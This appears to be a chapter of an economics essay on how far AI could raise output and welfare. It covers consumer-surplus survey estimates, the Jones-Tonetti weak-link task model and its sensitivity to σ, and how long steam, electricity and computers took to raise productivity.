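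The total depends heavily on a minority of users. If everyone valued AI as the median user does, the total would be only $16 billion. The calculation values AI at no more than $500 for anyone, but 12% of respondents refused even that much. If those people really wanted $1,000, the mean would rise by $60 and the total by $83 billion. The published mean and median imply a curve that falls so slowly that the area under it would be infinite without a cap. The $172 billion therefore depends partly on the choice of $500 as the highest offer.

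Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss several other weaknesses. People may answer differently when the offer is hypothetical, and those who join online surveys may like AI more than other users do. A year without AI might be more than 12 times as bad as a month without it. Respondents may forget about AI built into search engines and other services. Asking people how much they would accept to give something up also usually produces a higher figure than asking how much they would pay to get it.

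Adding up individual answers can also give too high a total, because each respondent imagines losing AI while everyone else keeps it. A job applicant might want a lot of money to give up AI help with applications while rivals still have it, but would lose much less if nobody had it.

Consumers around the world paid about $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025, so the American surplus alone is 12 times as large as global consumer spending. For a ratio that high, the alternative would have to cost about 160,000 times as much as AI if the elasticity is −1, or about 50 times as much if it is −0.5. The simplest explanation for the ratio is that most users pay nothing, which makes revenue a poor measure of what AI costs. If companies provide free access at a loss, their investors are paying for part of the consumer surplus, and society gains less than users do. McClelland's objection to railroad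 rates also applies here, since a lower price does not always mean a lower cost.

Even so, $172 billion is only a little over half a percent of American GDP, which is close to the 0.9% from the calculation for paid work. Adding the two figures would count some benefits twice, because about half of the respondents use AI for work.

### Which gains reach GDP

GDP includes subscriptions but not consumer surplus, so it leaves out most of these gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a second measure, GDP-B, that includes them. The effects on ordinary GDP depend on who uses AI and what happens to the time it saves.

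| What happens | Effect on real GDP |
|---|---|
| A company produces more with the same staff | Rises |
| A company improves its service at the same price | Rises only if statisticians detect the improvement |
| An employee finishes early and rests | None |
| Someone uses a free chatbot to plan a vacation | None, apart from any advertising revenue |

Leunig notes that a social saving for railroads includes time saved by commuters and vacationers, although national income counts only time saved during paid hours. AI can save time even during paid hours without raising GDP. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which the time workers saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the change in their output. Workers spent much of the saved time on leisure at work. If that pattern holds widely, the 0.9% calculated from work hours could benefit workers while barely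 changing GDP.

Official statistics can even show productivity falling when a service improves. Brynjolfsson notes that cash machines made banking more convenient but could lower measured productivity because customers wrote fewer checks. An AI assistant that solves a customer's problem in one call instead of three could have the same effect if statisticians measure output by the number of calls.

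The gap between GDP and welfare may be large over long periods. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* describes how Trammell and Jones tried to estimate this gap from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If people's willingness to pay for safety grows much faster than their consumption, their lives have probably improved in ways that consumption does not capture. By this measure, American lifetime well-being has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, while measures based on consumption have only doubled. Trammell and Jones call the calculation "just suggestive", and under less favorable assumptions it shows almost no improvement or a decline. But if their main estimate is roughly right, even a sound upper limit on AI's contribution to GDP could be far below what AI is worth to people.

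## What happens to output when some tasks become free

If AI makes a task completely free, people could use an unlimited amount of it. Fogel's formula would then multiply the old price by an unlimited quantity and give an unlimited saving. To get a finite answer, an economist needs a model of how the rest of the economy limits the gain.

Jones and Tonetti have built such a model, and some of its results are surprisingly small. In a talk to Stanford alumni in May 2026, Jones used it to argue that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer".

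### Tasks as weak links

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, production requires many tasks. Firms do each task with workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines can fully replace workers within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so every task is essential and can limit how much the others add to output.

Economists call such tasks **weak links**. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

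The simplest case has two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5. Output is then

output = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task. If workers produce 100 units of each, output is 50. If machines then make the first task unlimited, 1/*Y*₁ falls to zero and output rises to 100. It can't rise any further, because there are still only 100 units of the second task. So making half of this economy infinitely productive doubles its output.

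For any number of tasks and any σ below one, the model's formula is

output^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of (weight × task output^((σ−1)/σ))

If markets are competitive, each task's share of the sum on the right equals its share of total cost. Suppose tasks with a combined cost share *s* become infinitely productive. The exponent is negative, so their part of the sum falls to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value. If the output of all other tasks stays the same, solving for output gives

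new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this to three cases that Jones and Tonetti discuss. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, at one-third of GDP, which is half of labor's two-thirds share.

| Tasks that become free | Cost share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.9% | +2.0% | +6.2% |
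| Cognitive work | 33% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Nearly all tasks | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

*Output after the change, if the output of all other tasks stays the same*

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, but Jones's figure of 2% for software comes from a σ of 0.5. At that value, the gain from making a small group of tasks free is about equal to the group's share of costs. The 2% cost share is probably too low, because it is based on the software publishing industry, which leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers.

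Output has a limit only if σ is below one. Free software would raise output by 20% at a σ of 0.9 and multiply it by 7.4 at 0.99. As σ approaches one, the exponent σ/(1−σ) grows without limit, and at one, making even a single task free would make output infinite.

### What the freed workers do

Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes". This is a strong assumption for cognitive work, because a third of GDP currently goes to the people who do it. If machines take over that work and the output of all other tasks stays the same, the people who did it no longer produce anything.

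The reasoning that makes Acemoglu's formula a lower bound also works here. If making some tasks free releases a third of the economy's inputs, those inputs could be used to expand all other tasks by half, and the free tasks could expand to match. Output would then rise by at least 50%, even if σ were zero. A gain of 19% is possible only if most of the freed inputs are left unused.

ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) uses the same mechanism to argue that replacing workers raises productivity more than assisting them. Replaced workers are all available for other jobs, while assisted workers are mostly still busy.

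Suppose the freed workers move to the other tasks and are as productive there as the inputs already in use. The output of those tasks then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), and total output rises with it. Multiplying the earlier result by this factor gives

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − *s*) = (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1−σ))

At a σ of 0.3, free cognitive work now raises output by 78% instead of 19%. Free software raises it by 2.9% instead of 0.9%, and making 95% of tasks free multiplies it by 72 instead of 3.6.

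Jones and Tonetti don't publish these figures, but elsewhere in their paper they use the exponent 1/(1−σ) to show how much more productive labor becomes when the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Their simulations of future growth also let workers move between tasks, so the problem affects only the simple examples.

The 78% figure depends on the assumption that former office workers can add to every remaining task, including those that machines do. The next table compares this assumption with alternatives, assuming that the remaining two-thirds of GDP is half labor and half capital.

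| What happens after cognitive work becomes free | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Cognitive workers produce nothing | 19% |
| They join the other workers, with no new machines or buildings | 48% |
| They add equally to all remaining tasks, including those machines do | 78% |
| They join the other workers, and investment continues until capital earns its old return | 169% |

*Illustrative calculation with σ = 0.3*

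In the last row, the economy needs 2.7 times as much capital, which would take many years to build. Workers would also need time to move into other kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues found that when unemployed managers and professionals in the United States get a new job, only 10% of them leave cognitive work, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. The gain could therefore be close to the 19% in the first few years, but the larger figures become more plausible over several decades.

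Their own extreme scenario shows how quickly an economy could pass the limit from the fixed-output formula. By 2030 in that scenario, AI does 30% of labor's tasks, which account for 18% of all costs, and makes those tasks a little more than twice as productive. At their σ of 0.5, the formula caps the gain at 22%, even with infinite productivity in those tasks. But GDP ends up 32% higher than without AI, although 12% of the labor force is unemployed. Many workers have moved to other occupations, and the capital stock is 56% larger.

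The 19% figure is therefore not an upper bound on what free cognitive work could add to GDP. Assuming infinite productivity makes it too high, but assuming that displaced workers stay idle makes it too low, and the second error can easily be larger.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. By one definition, it contributed zero, because a firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. A social saving calculated for the year of the switch would miss nearly all of this gain.

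The calculation that includes the later gains assumes that firms stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950. Machines keep improving at their actual rates, but only on the tasks they already had. Those tasks become so cheap that by 2023 capital earns almost none of the income in the private business sector, compared with 42% in reality. Further improvements to the machines then add little to output, because the tasks people still perform limit how much the economy can produce.

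TFP in the private business sector grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Without further automation, annual growth would have been 87% lower, and TFP would have risen by roughly 12% over the whole period instead of 140%.

The estimate requires the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. To get it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for an industry, all of which had to exist in 1950 and be possible for people to do. Then they asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. In the private business sector, the average task went from 33% automated in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

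Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. The table shows how the result changes with σ and the speed of automation.

| Assumption | How much faster machines improved than people (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost since 1950 (at least) |
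|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not given |

A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying. If the chatbot overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, machines may not have improved noticeably faster than people, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much.

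The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In a February 2026 talk, summarized by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation. Their abstract from the same month said that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and they changed this figure to 3 points in March. Automation was probably important to growth, but 87% is only a rough indication of how important.

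### Removing one technology or all of them

Jones and Tonetti calculate that Americans would have been about half as productive without 73 years of further automation, while Fogel estimated that doing without railroads would have reduced national product by less than 5%. The two results are compatible because the counterfactuals are very different. Fogel removed one technology and let people use boats, wagons and new canals instead, whereas Jones and Tonetti remove every new use of machines, so a firm that can't use one machine can't turn to another.

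For example, suppose a bakery can pay workers $100 a day to slice its bread or use either of two machines that each cost $10 a day. If either machine had never existed, the bakery would use the other and lose nothing, so the social saving of each machine is zero. But if neither existed, the bakery would lose $90 a day.

Fogel's estimate of what railroads saved on long-distance farm trade likewise rose from 0.6% of GNP to more than a third when he ruled out boats as well as railroads. So even if each invention of the past century had a small social saving, their combined value could be enormous, and adding up the separate savings would not show it.

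The same applies to AI. A competitor's model can replace any one model, but the next-best alternative to all AI models together is often a person.

Jones and Tonetti's frozen economy probably overstates the importance of automation, though. They assume that machines and workers would have improved as fast as they actually did. They acknowledge that research would probably have gone in other directions if firms could not automate new tasks. Inventors might have worked harder on tools and methods that make people faster, much as a country without railroads could have built Fogel's extra canals.

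### Evidence that σ is below one

Jones and Tonetti base their σ mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. They cite Gechert and colleagues, whose analysis of many such studies suggests an elasticity of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7.

These elasticities should be higher than σ, because when wages rise, a firm can give some of its workers' tasks to machines. This makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The studies are therefore good evidence that σ was well below one in the economy they cover.

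A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing power has become extremely cheap. If it could easily replace other inputs, private businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on computers. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. People use far more computing power than before, but not enough to offset the fall in its price.

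Computers' share of income also depends on how many tasks they do, so it doesn't measure σ alone. Its rise in the 1990s may mean that new uses outweighed falling prices for a while. AI's share of income could rise for the same reason, even if σ is low.

Jones also points to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones says this is because reading scans is only one of their tasks. If the tasks in a job are complements, automating some of them can make a worker's remaining tasks more valuable.

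The evidence is less consistent for broader groups of tasks. Korinek and colleagues chose a σ of 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates are above one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows how firms that differ in their ability to use AI can add up to an economy with a σ below one, but its model assumes that σ is below one, so it does not help to establish the value.

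Even Jones's work seems to use more than one value of σ. McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave Jones's σ as 0.2 in July 2026, which would reduce the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 11%. Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19% from an article Jones published that summer, but in that article cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that larger share if σ is 0.2, so two quite different assumptions about the economy lead to the same number.

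### Can AI remove the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks at once. In reality, a task that holds back the economy becomes expensive, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on that task in particular.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some support to this objection. In its model, machines learn tasks from data. When tasks are hard to replace with each other, the most investment goes to the weak links, which are the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

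But inventors had the same incentive in the past, so the rate of 1.7% a year already includes whatever they achieved by working on the most expensive tasks. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes the search for solutions more successful than it used to be, which is possible but doesn't follow from a stronger incentive alone.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside labor and ordinary capital. Companies could add digital workers through investment, while the number of human workers grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people fully within a task, so digital workers would make a large difference only if they could do tasks that other machines can't. In the formula, doing so would raise the cost share *s* and leave σ unchanged.

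When *s* is already high, a small increase can raise output a great deal. At a σ of 0.3, raising *s* from 95% to 99% of tasks doubles output from 3.6 to 7.2 times its original level if the freed workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, output rises from 72 to 720 times its original level. At 100%, the formula gives no limit on output.

McCluskey criticizes this last step, arguing that σ "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor". He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. He still expects weak links after that, such as energy shortages, but thinks most of them won't involve human labor. He also points out that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

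McCluskey is right that a low σ can't make human work a bottleneck if machines can do all of it. His disagreement with Jones is therefore mainly about robots. Progress on computer-based work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, is only indirect evidence about what robots can do.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to do some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey replies that AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks are necessary for economic growth. But GDP includes child care and nursing as well as the output of factories and data centers. If such services stay expensive while everything else gets cheaper, people will spend a growing share of their income on them, and slow progress in these services will hold back GDP growth even if no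 factory depends on them.

New goods are harder to represent in the model because its list of tasks never grows. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as using a GPS-guided tractor to till the soil. Their reason is technical. If every task is essential, adding another can reduce output, because it is one more thing that can hold back production.

This works well for tractors but less well for a new kind of entertainment that can replace something people used to buy. If free cognitive work led to many such goods, people could shift their spending away from the things that remain scarce, and the limit on output would be higher. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of the model with new goods and found that many of its predictions were the same, but left a full analysis to future research.

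AI may also help people with the tasks it can't take over, for example by guiding an electrician through an unfamiliar repair. Coey notes that the model leaves this out, since each task in it uses either people or machines. The effect could be large because, once cognitive work is free, total output rises in proportion to the output of the other tasks. If AI also made all those tasks 10% more productive, the 19% gain would become 31%, even if nobody changed jobs.

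Coey's broadest objection is that numbers from the past 40 years or more may not describe an economy with advanced AI. This applies to σ as well as to the parameters Coey discusses. The low estimates come from a time when machines could do only some kinds of work, and new products or ways of organizing a company could make the remaining tasks easier to avoid. Coey offers no alternative estimate and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". A σ of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point, but raising it to 0.75 increases the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 238%, and no study of the economy before AI can rule out the higher value afterward.

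## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to raise productivity

Jones and Tonetti model how far output can rise when some tasks become free. Another reason many economists expect modest growth from AI is that important technologies have always taken a long time to raise productivity. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples of a **general-purpose technology**, one that businesses use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, and electricity about 40.

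### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to British growth in each period up to 1910. He used growth accounting, in which a technology raises output per worker in two ways. Workers get more of the new equipment, and the industry that supplies it or runs it becomes more productive:

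contribution to growth = (equipment's share of income × growth in equipment per worker) + (industry's share of output × the industry's TFP growth)

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam engines earned 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points a year. For the second part, Crafts used a social saving. After adjusting for inflation, one horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Britain used about 9.7 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over the 40 years.

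The table counts both stationary engines and railways as steam technology and compares them with American information technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment). Crafts took the American figures from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Period | From more equipment per worker | From the industry's TFP growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
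| | 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

*Contribution to growth in output per worker, percentage points a year*

Over 150 years, steam raised British output per worker by a little over 20%, and only a twentieth of that gain came before 1830. Even when steam's contribution was at its peak, two-thirds of it came from railways.

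Computers contributed more in the 1970s and 1980s than steam did in its best period. The comparison slightly favors computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Without that adjustment, computers' contribution would be about 0.5 instead of 0.68, still more than steam's. *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (Crafts 2010) later estimated that by 2006 computers had done about as much for American productivity as steam did for Britain's in a century and a half.

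Computers accounted for half of the growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, although the economist Robert Solow famously remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Total growth was slow because other sources of growth were weak. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why people had expected more from computers so early.

Growth accounting is better at dating a technology's effect than at measuring its size. It overstates steam's contribution by leaving out what investors would have built instead of steam engines, and understates it by leaving out gains in other industries, such as those from larger factories. Crafts thinks these gains were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterward, so including them would make steam's effect look even later.

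Electricity had a shorter delay. Thomas Edison began selling power in New York in 1882, and motors were driving factory machines within about two years. Yet in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Only 3% of homes had electric light that year, according to the summary of Paul David's 1990 article on the electric motor in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) found that motors made up about 78% of factories' capacity for driving machinery by 1929.

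Productivity in American manufacturing grew faster after factories adopted electric motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

### Why the gains came late

The delay is partly because any technology that starts as a tiny share of the economy adds little to national growth at first, however good it is. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, faster than after 1870, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income in the earlier period. The increase in horsepower therefore added only about 0.004 percentage points to annual national growth.

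Steam power also saw limited use for a long time because it was expensive. A horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power was cheaper in many places, so in 1830 British waterwheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by mid-century, but they needed much better boilers, and engineers did not fully understand why high pressure saved coal until physicists worked out the theory of heat.

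The cost of steam power fell by seven-eighths from 1760 to 1910. Crafts notes that the cost of computing fell by about 50% a year between 1950 and 2005, which amounts to a fall of seven-eighths every three years.

Factory owners who wanted electricity faced a different difficulty, because the gains depended on the building's layout. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners mostly used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which was called group drive. The machines stayed where they were, so the saving was limited.

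With unit drive, each machine has its own motor. The walls no longer had to support shafts, so owners could put up light, single-story buildings. They could also arrange the machines in the order of the work and change one department without stopping the whole plant. But owners had little reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked well, which David and Wright say explains much of the delay. Many companies switched only when they built new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s.

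Cheap electricity also required investment by other companies. The real price of electricity fell sharply only after about 1914, once utilities had built large power stations and connected them across regions. To do so, they had to escape regulation by individual towns and find investors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives a longer list of what a general-purpose technology needs, including new skills, laws, types of organization and habits. David thinks putting all of this in place usually takes decades.

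Changes in the workforce mattered too. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and by the 1920s the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers stayed longer in their jobs. This suited electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could disrupt the flow of production. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of electricity and the new labor market.

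Policy can also lengthen the delay. Crafts cites evidence that strict employment protection held back investment in computers in Europe, because it made reorganizing work and retraining staff more expensive.

Some of these causes of delay apply to AI more than others. The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of steam power did, and most users can reach it through computers and networks they already have. AI developers need new data centers, but an insurance company can use a language model without replacing its offices. The company may still have to change who does what, how it checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. The electric factory is therefore a better guide to AI's likely delay than the early steam engine, mainly for the part of the delay that came from reorganizing work.

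### Social savings at different dates

An estimate of social savings depends heavily on the year it covers. Leunig reports Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that steam engines were worth about 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, with Watt's improvements responsible for about half. Turnpikes, the toll roads of the time, were worth at least 1.65% in 1815, about eight times as much. Both studies are careful, but the steam figure comes from a time when there were only about 12,000 horsepower of Watt engines and no railways, so an economist who used it as a limit on the value of steam would have been badly wrong.

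Tractors also took half a century to produce a large social saving. American companies began selling them in 1902, but farms had only about 1,000 gasoline tractors in 1910, so the saving was close to zero. By 1954 farmers had 4.3 million. Steckel and White calculated what it would have cost to grow that year's crops with the horses and mules of 1910, and put the saving at $29.2 billion, or 8.0% of GNP, one of the largest figures for any single machine.

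Ford's production line raised productivity much faster. The social saving on the Model T alone reached about 1% of US GDP in seven years. *Spinning Welfare* (Leunig and Voth, 2011) extends the calculation to the whole American car industry and also applies it to British cotton spinning.

| Innovation | Year measured | Years since it began | Social saving, % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | 1800 | 31 (from Watt's patent) | 0.2 |
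| Tractors, United States | 1954 | 52 | 8.0 |
| Model T production line | 1916 | 7 | about 1 |
| Mass production of all American cars | 1923 | 15 | 14.7 |
| Machine spinning of cotton, Britain | 1820 | 36 | 17.6 |

Because prices fell so far, the last two figures greatly overstate the gain to buyers. The average price of a car fell by 85% in real terms between 1908 and 1923, from $2,126 to $317, while sales rose from 64,000 to 3.6 million. If demand rose in a straight line as the price fell, buyers gained 7.5% of GDP, but Leunig and Voth's preferred estimate is only about 2%. They estimate the gain from cotton at about 6%. These are still large gains from making one product more cheaply, and they arrived much sooner than the gains from steam.

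The production line raised productivity quickly partly because the car already existed. People knew what it was for, and many more would buy one if the price fell. Ford also controlled the whole process, so it could rearrange its factory without waiting for anyone else. The time to assemble a chassis fell from about 12.5 hours to 93 minutes within a year.

These advantages are not enough to ensure fast adoption, though. Farmers also sold familiar products and controlled their own land, yet tractors took 50 years to spread. The first models weighed 10 tons or more and were useful for little besides plowing and threshing. A tractor that could also cultivate growing crops appeared only in 1925, and the design did not settle until about 1934. Adoption was slow before then mostly because the machines were not good enough. Tractors then spread to most of the remaining farms in about 25 years.

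Ford's main inputs were already available when it set up the assembly line at Highland Park. The factory ran on electric motors, and American manufacturers had spent decades learning to make interchangeable parts. So the Model T's seven years came at the end of a much longer development. AI companies have a similar advantage, since they can sell to billions of people who already have phones and internet connections. The gains may come fastest from new companies that organize their work around AI from the start, as Ford organized its factory around the line, and slowest from established organizations that have to change how they work.

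### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that a company adopting a new technology has to spend a lot on training, new procedures and reorganization. This spending is an investment because it pays off later, but official statistics mostly do not count it as one.

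Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods and redesign the company's procedures around AI. Their work is as valuable as the goods they would have made, so the company has built an asset worth 20 units. From the third year on, everyone makes goods again, and the new procedures earn a normal return of 15%, or three extra units a year.

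| | Goods | Redesign work | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onward | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

*Illustrative figures*

Statisticians who count only goods and workers record a 10% fall in productivity and then a 14% rise, although true productivity never changed. The company made less in the first two years because it was investing, and the three extra units are the return on that investment. On a chart, the measurement error dips and then rises, like the letter J. A useful technology would normally raise true productivity as well, so the official figures could fall even while the economy was becoming more productive.

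Nobody records the value of redesigned procedures, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from the stock market. If companies with an extra dollar of computer equipment are worth three dollars more to investors, the other two dollars may be the value of the training and reorganization that came with the equipment. Using this method, they estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the difference than hardware does. They found a small but growing effect for AI.

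The widening gap means that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. That is a large error when normal growth is about 1%, but it is too small to hide transformative growth, which would require about two extra points a year. Mismeasurement could hide that much growth only if companies were investing far more in reorganizing for AI than they did for computers. The estimate also depends on share prices, which can be high because of monopoly profits or excessive optimism. In either case, the method would overstate the hidden investment.

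### Whether the delays have become shorter

Countries now adopt new technologies sooner after their invention than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. In this larger sample, the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

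Part of this decline may be an artifact. A technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have an observed lag of 50 years, and countries that will adopt it late are missing from the data. Other evidence comes from *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, in which Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in how much they use a technology have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

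However, early adoption does not guarantee early gains. The United States adopted electric power almost as soon as it was available, but its factories took about 40 years to benefit. Gains also depend on how intensively a technology is used, and Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

The three general-purpose technologies are more direct evidence, and the delays before they raised productivity got shorter over time. Crafts suggests that societies have become better at using new technologies because they have more scientific knowledge, spend more on research and have better capital markets. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he says that AI should affect productivity sooner than steam and electricity did. In *A New Industrial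 Revolution?* (2025), Kishtainy draws the same conclusion from the experience with computers.

The historical average cannot show when AI will raise productivity, because it comes from only three cases and the length of each delay depends on where one starts counting. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines decades before Watt's patent. Companies bought their first computers in the 1950s, so the 1974 figures come two decades later. For AI, the count could start with the first neural networks in the 1950s or with ChatGPT in 2022. A 40-year delay would already be over under the first choice and would last until 2062 under the second.

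### From a delay to a gradual effect

A delay before a technology raises productivity does not limit how large its effect eventually becomes. In 1830, an economist who assumed that steam would keep contributing to productivity growth at the rate of the previous 30 years would have predicted 0.02 percentage points a year. The actual contribution in 1850–70 was 19 times as large.

Even after a long delay, a technology can raise productivity quickly. Motors had spread slowly for 35 years, but the gains from reorganizing factories around them came largely within one decade. Manufacturing TFP rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929, or almost 6% a year, and 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing improved faster than in the decade before. This growth was above the threshold of 3 to 5% a year for transformative growth, but only in one part of the economy. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose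 by 22%, or about 2% a year.

For AI to do the same to a whole economy, many industries would have to reorganize at about the same time. This is less likely because offices, shops, hospitals and building sites differ more from one another than factories did in the 1920s, but the history of electricity doesn't rule it out.

The argument from delays can also lead people to expect too much from a new technology. If a technology has no visible effect after ten years, its supporters can always say that the gains are still coming, and early statistics alone cannot distinguish a technology with a long delay from one that will never matter much. David expected computers to raise productivity eventually, but he warned that this was not guaranteed and that companies can spend years on approaches they later abandon.

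The record of steam, electricity and computers fits Moll and Imas's view that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but it provides very little evidence about growth in the long run, such as in 2080.

### Steady growth through every new technology

Even if AI eventually has a large effect, growth might not speed up. Jones observes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Delays cannot explain why electricity and the internal combustion engine didn't raise that rate, since both had their full effect long ago.

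Those technologies still mattered, because steady growth may be the sum of many one-time gains. The sources of growth have changed a great deal. David reports that American TFP, adjusted for the quality of labor and capital, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Income per person kept growing at a similar rate, so other sources, such as more capital, better education and a larger share of people in paid work, must have made up the difference. No known law requires these changes to offset each other. The steady 2% growth rate may be partly a coincidence, and a large enough shock to one source of growth could end it.

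Growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, which seems too long to be a coincidence. Even in 1996–2001, when computers contributed most, output per worker grew by only 2.4% a year, including the 1.79 percentage points that computers added. If AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, the best guess is that it will help keep growth near 2%.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

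AI may not resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, though. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually. But he argues that if AI replaces human labor in most kinds of work, the closest precedents are the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Both permanently changed how fast economies could grow.

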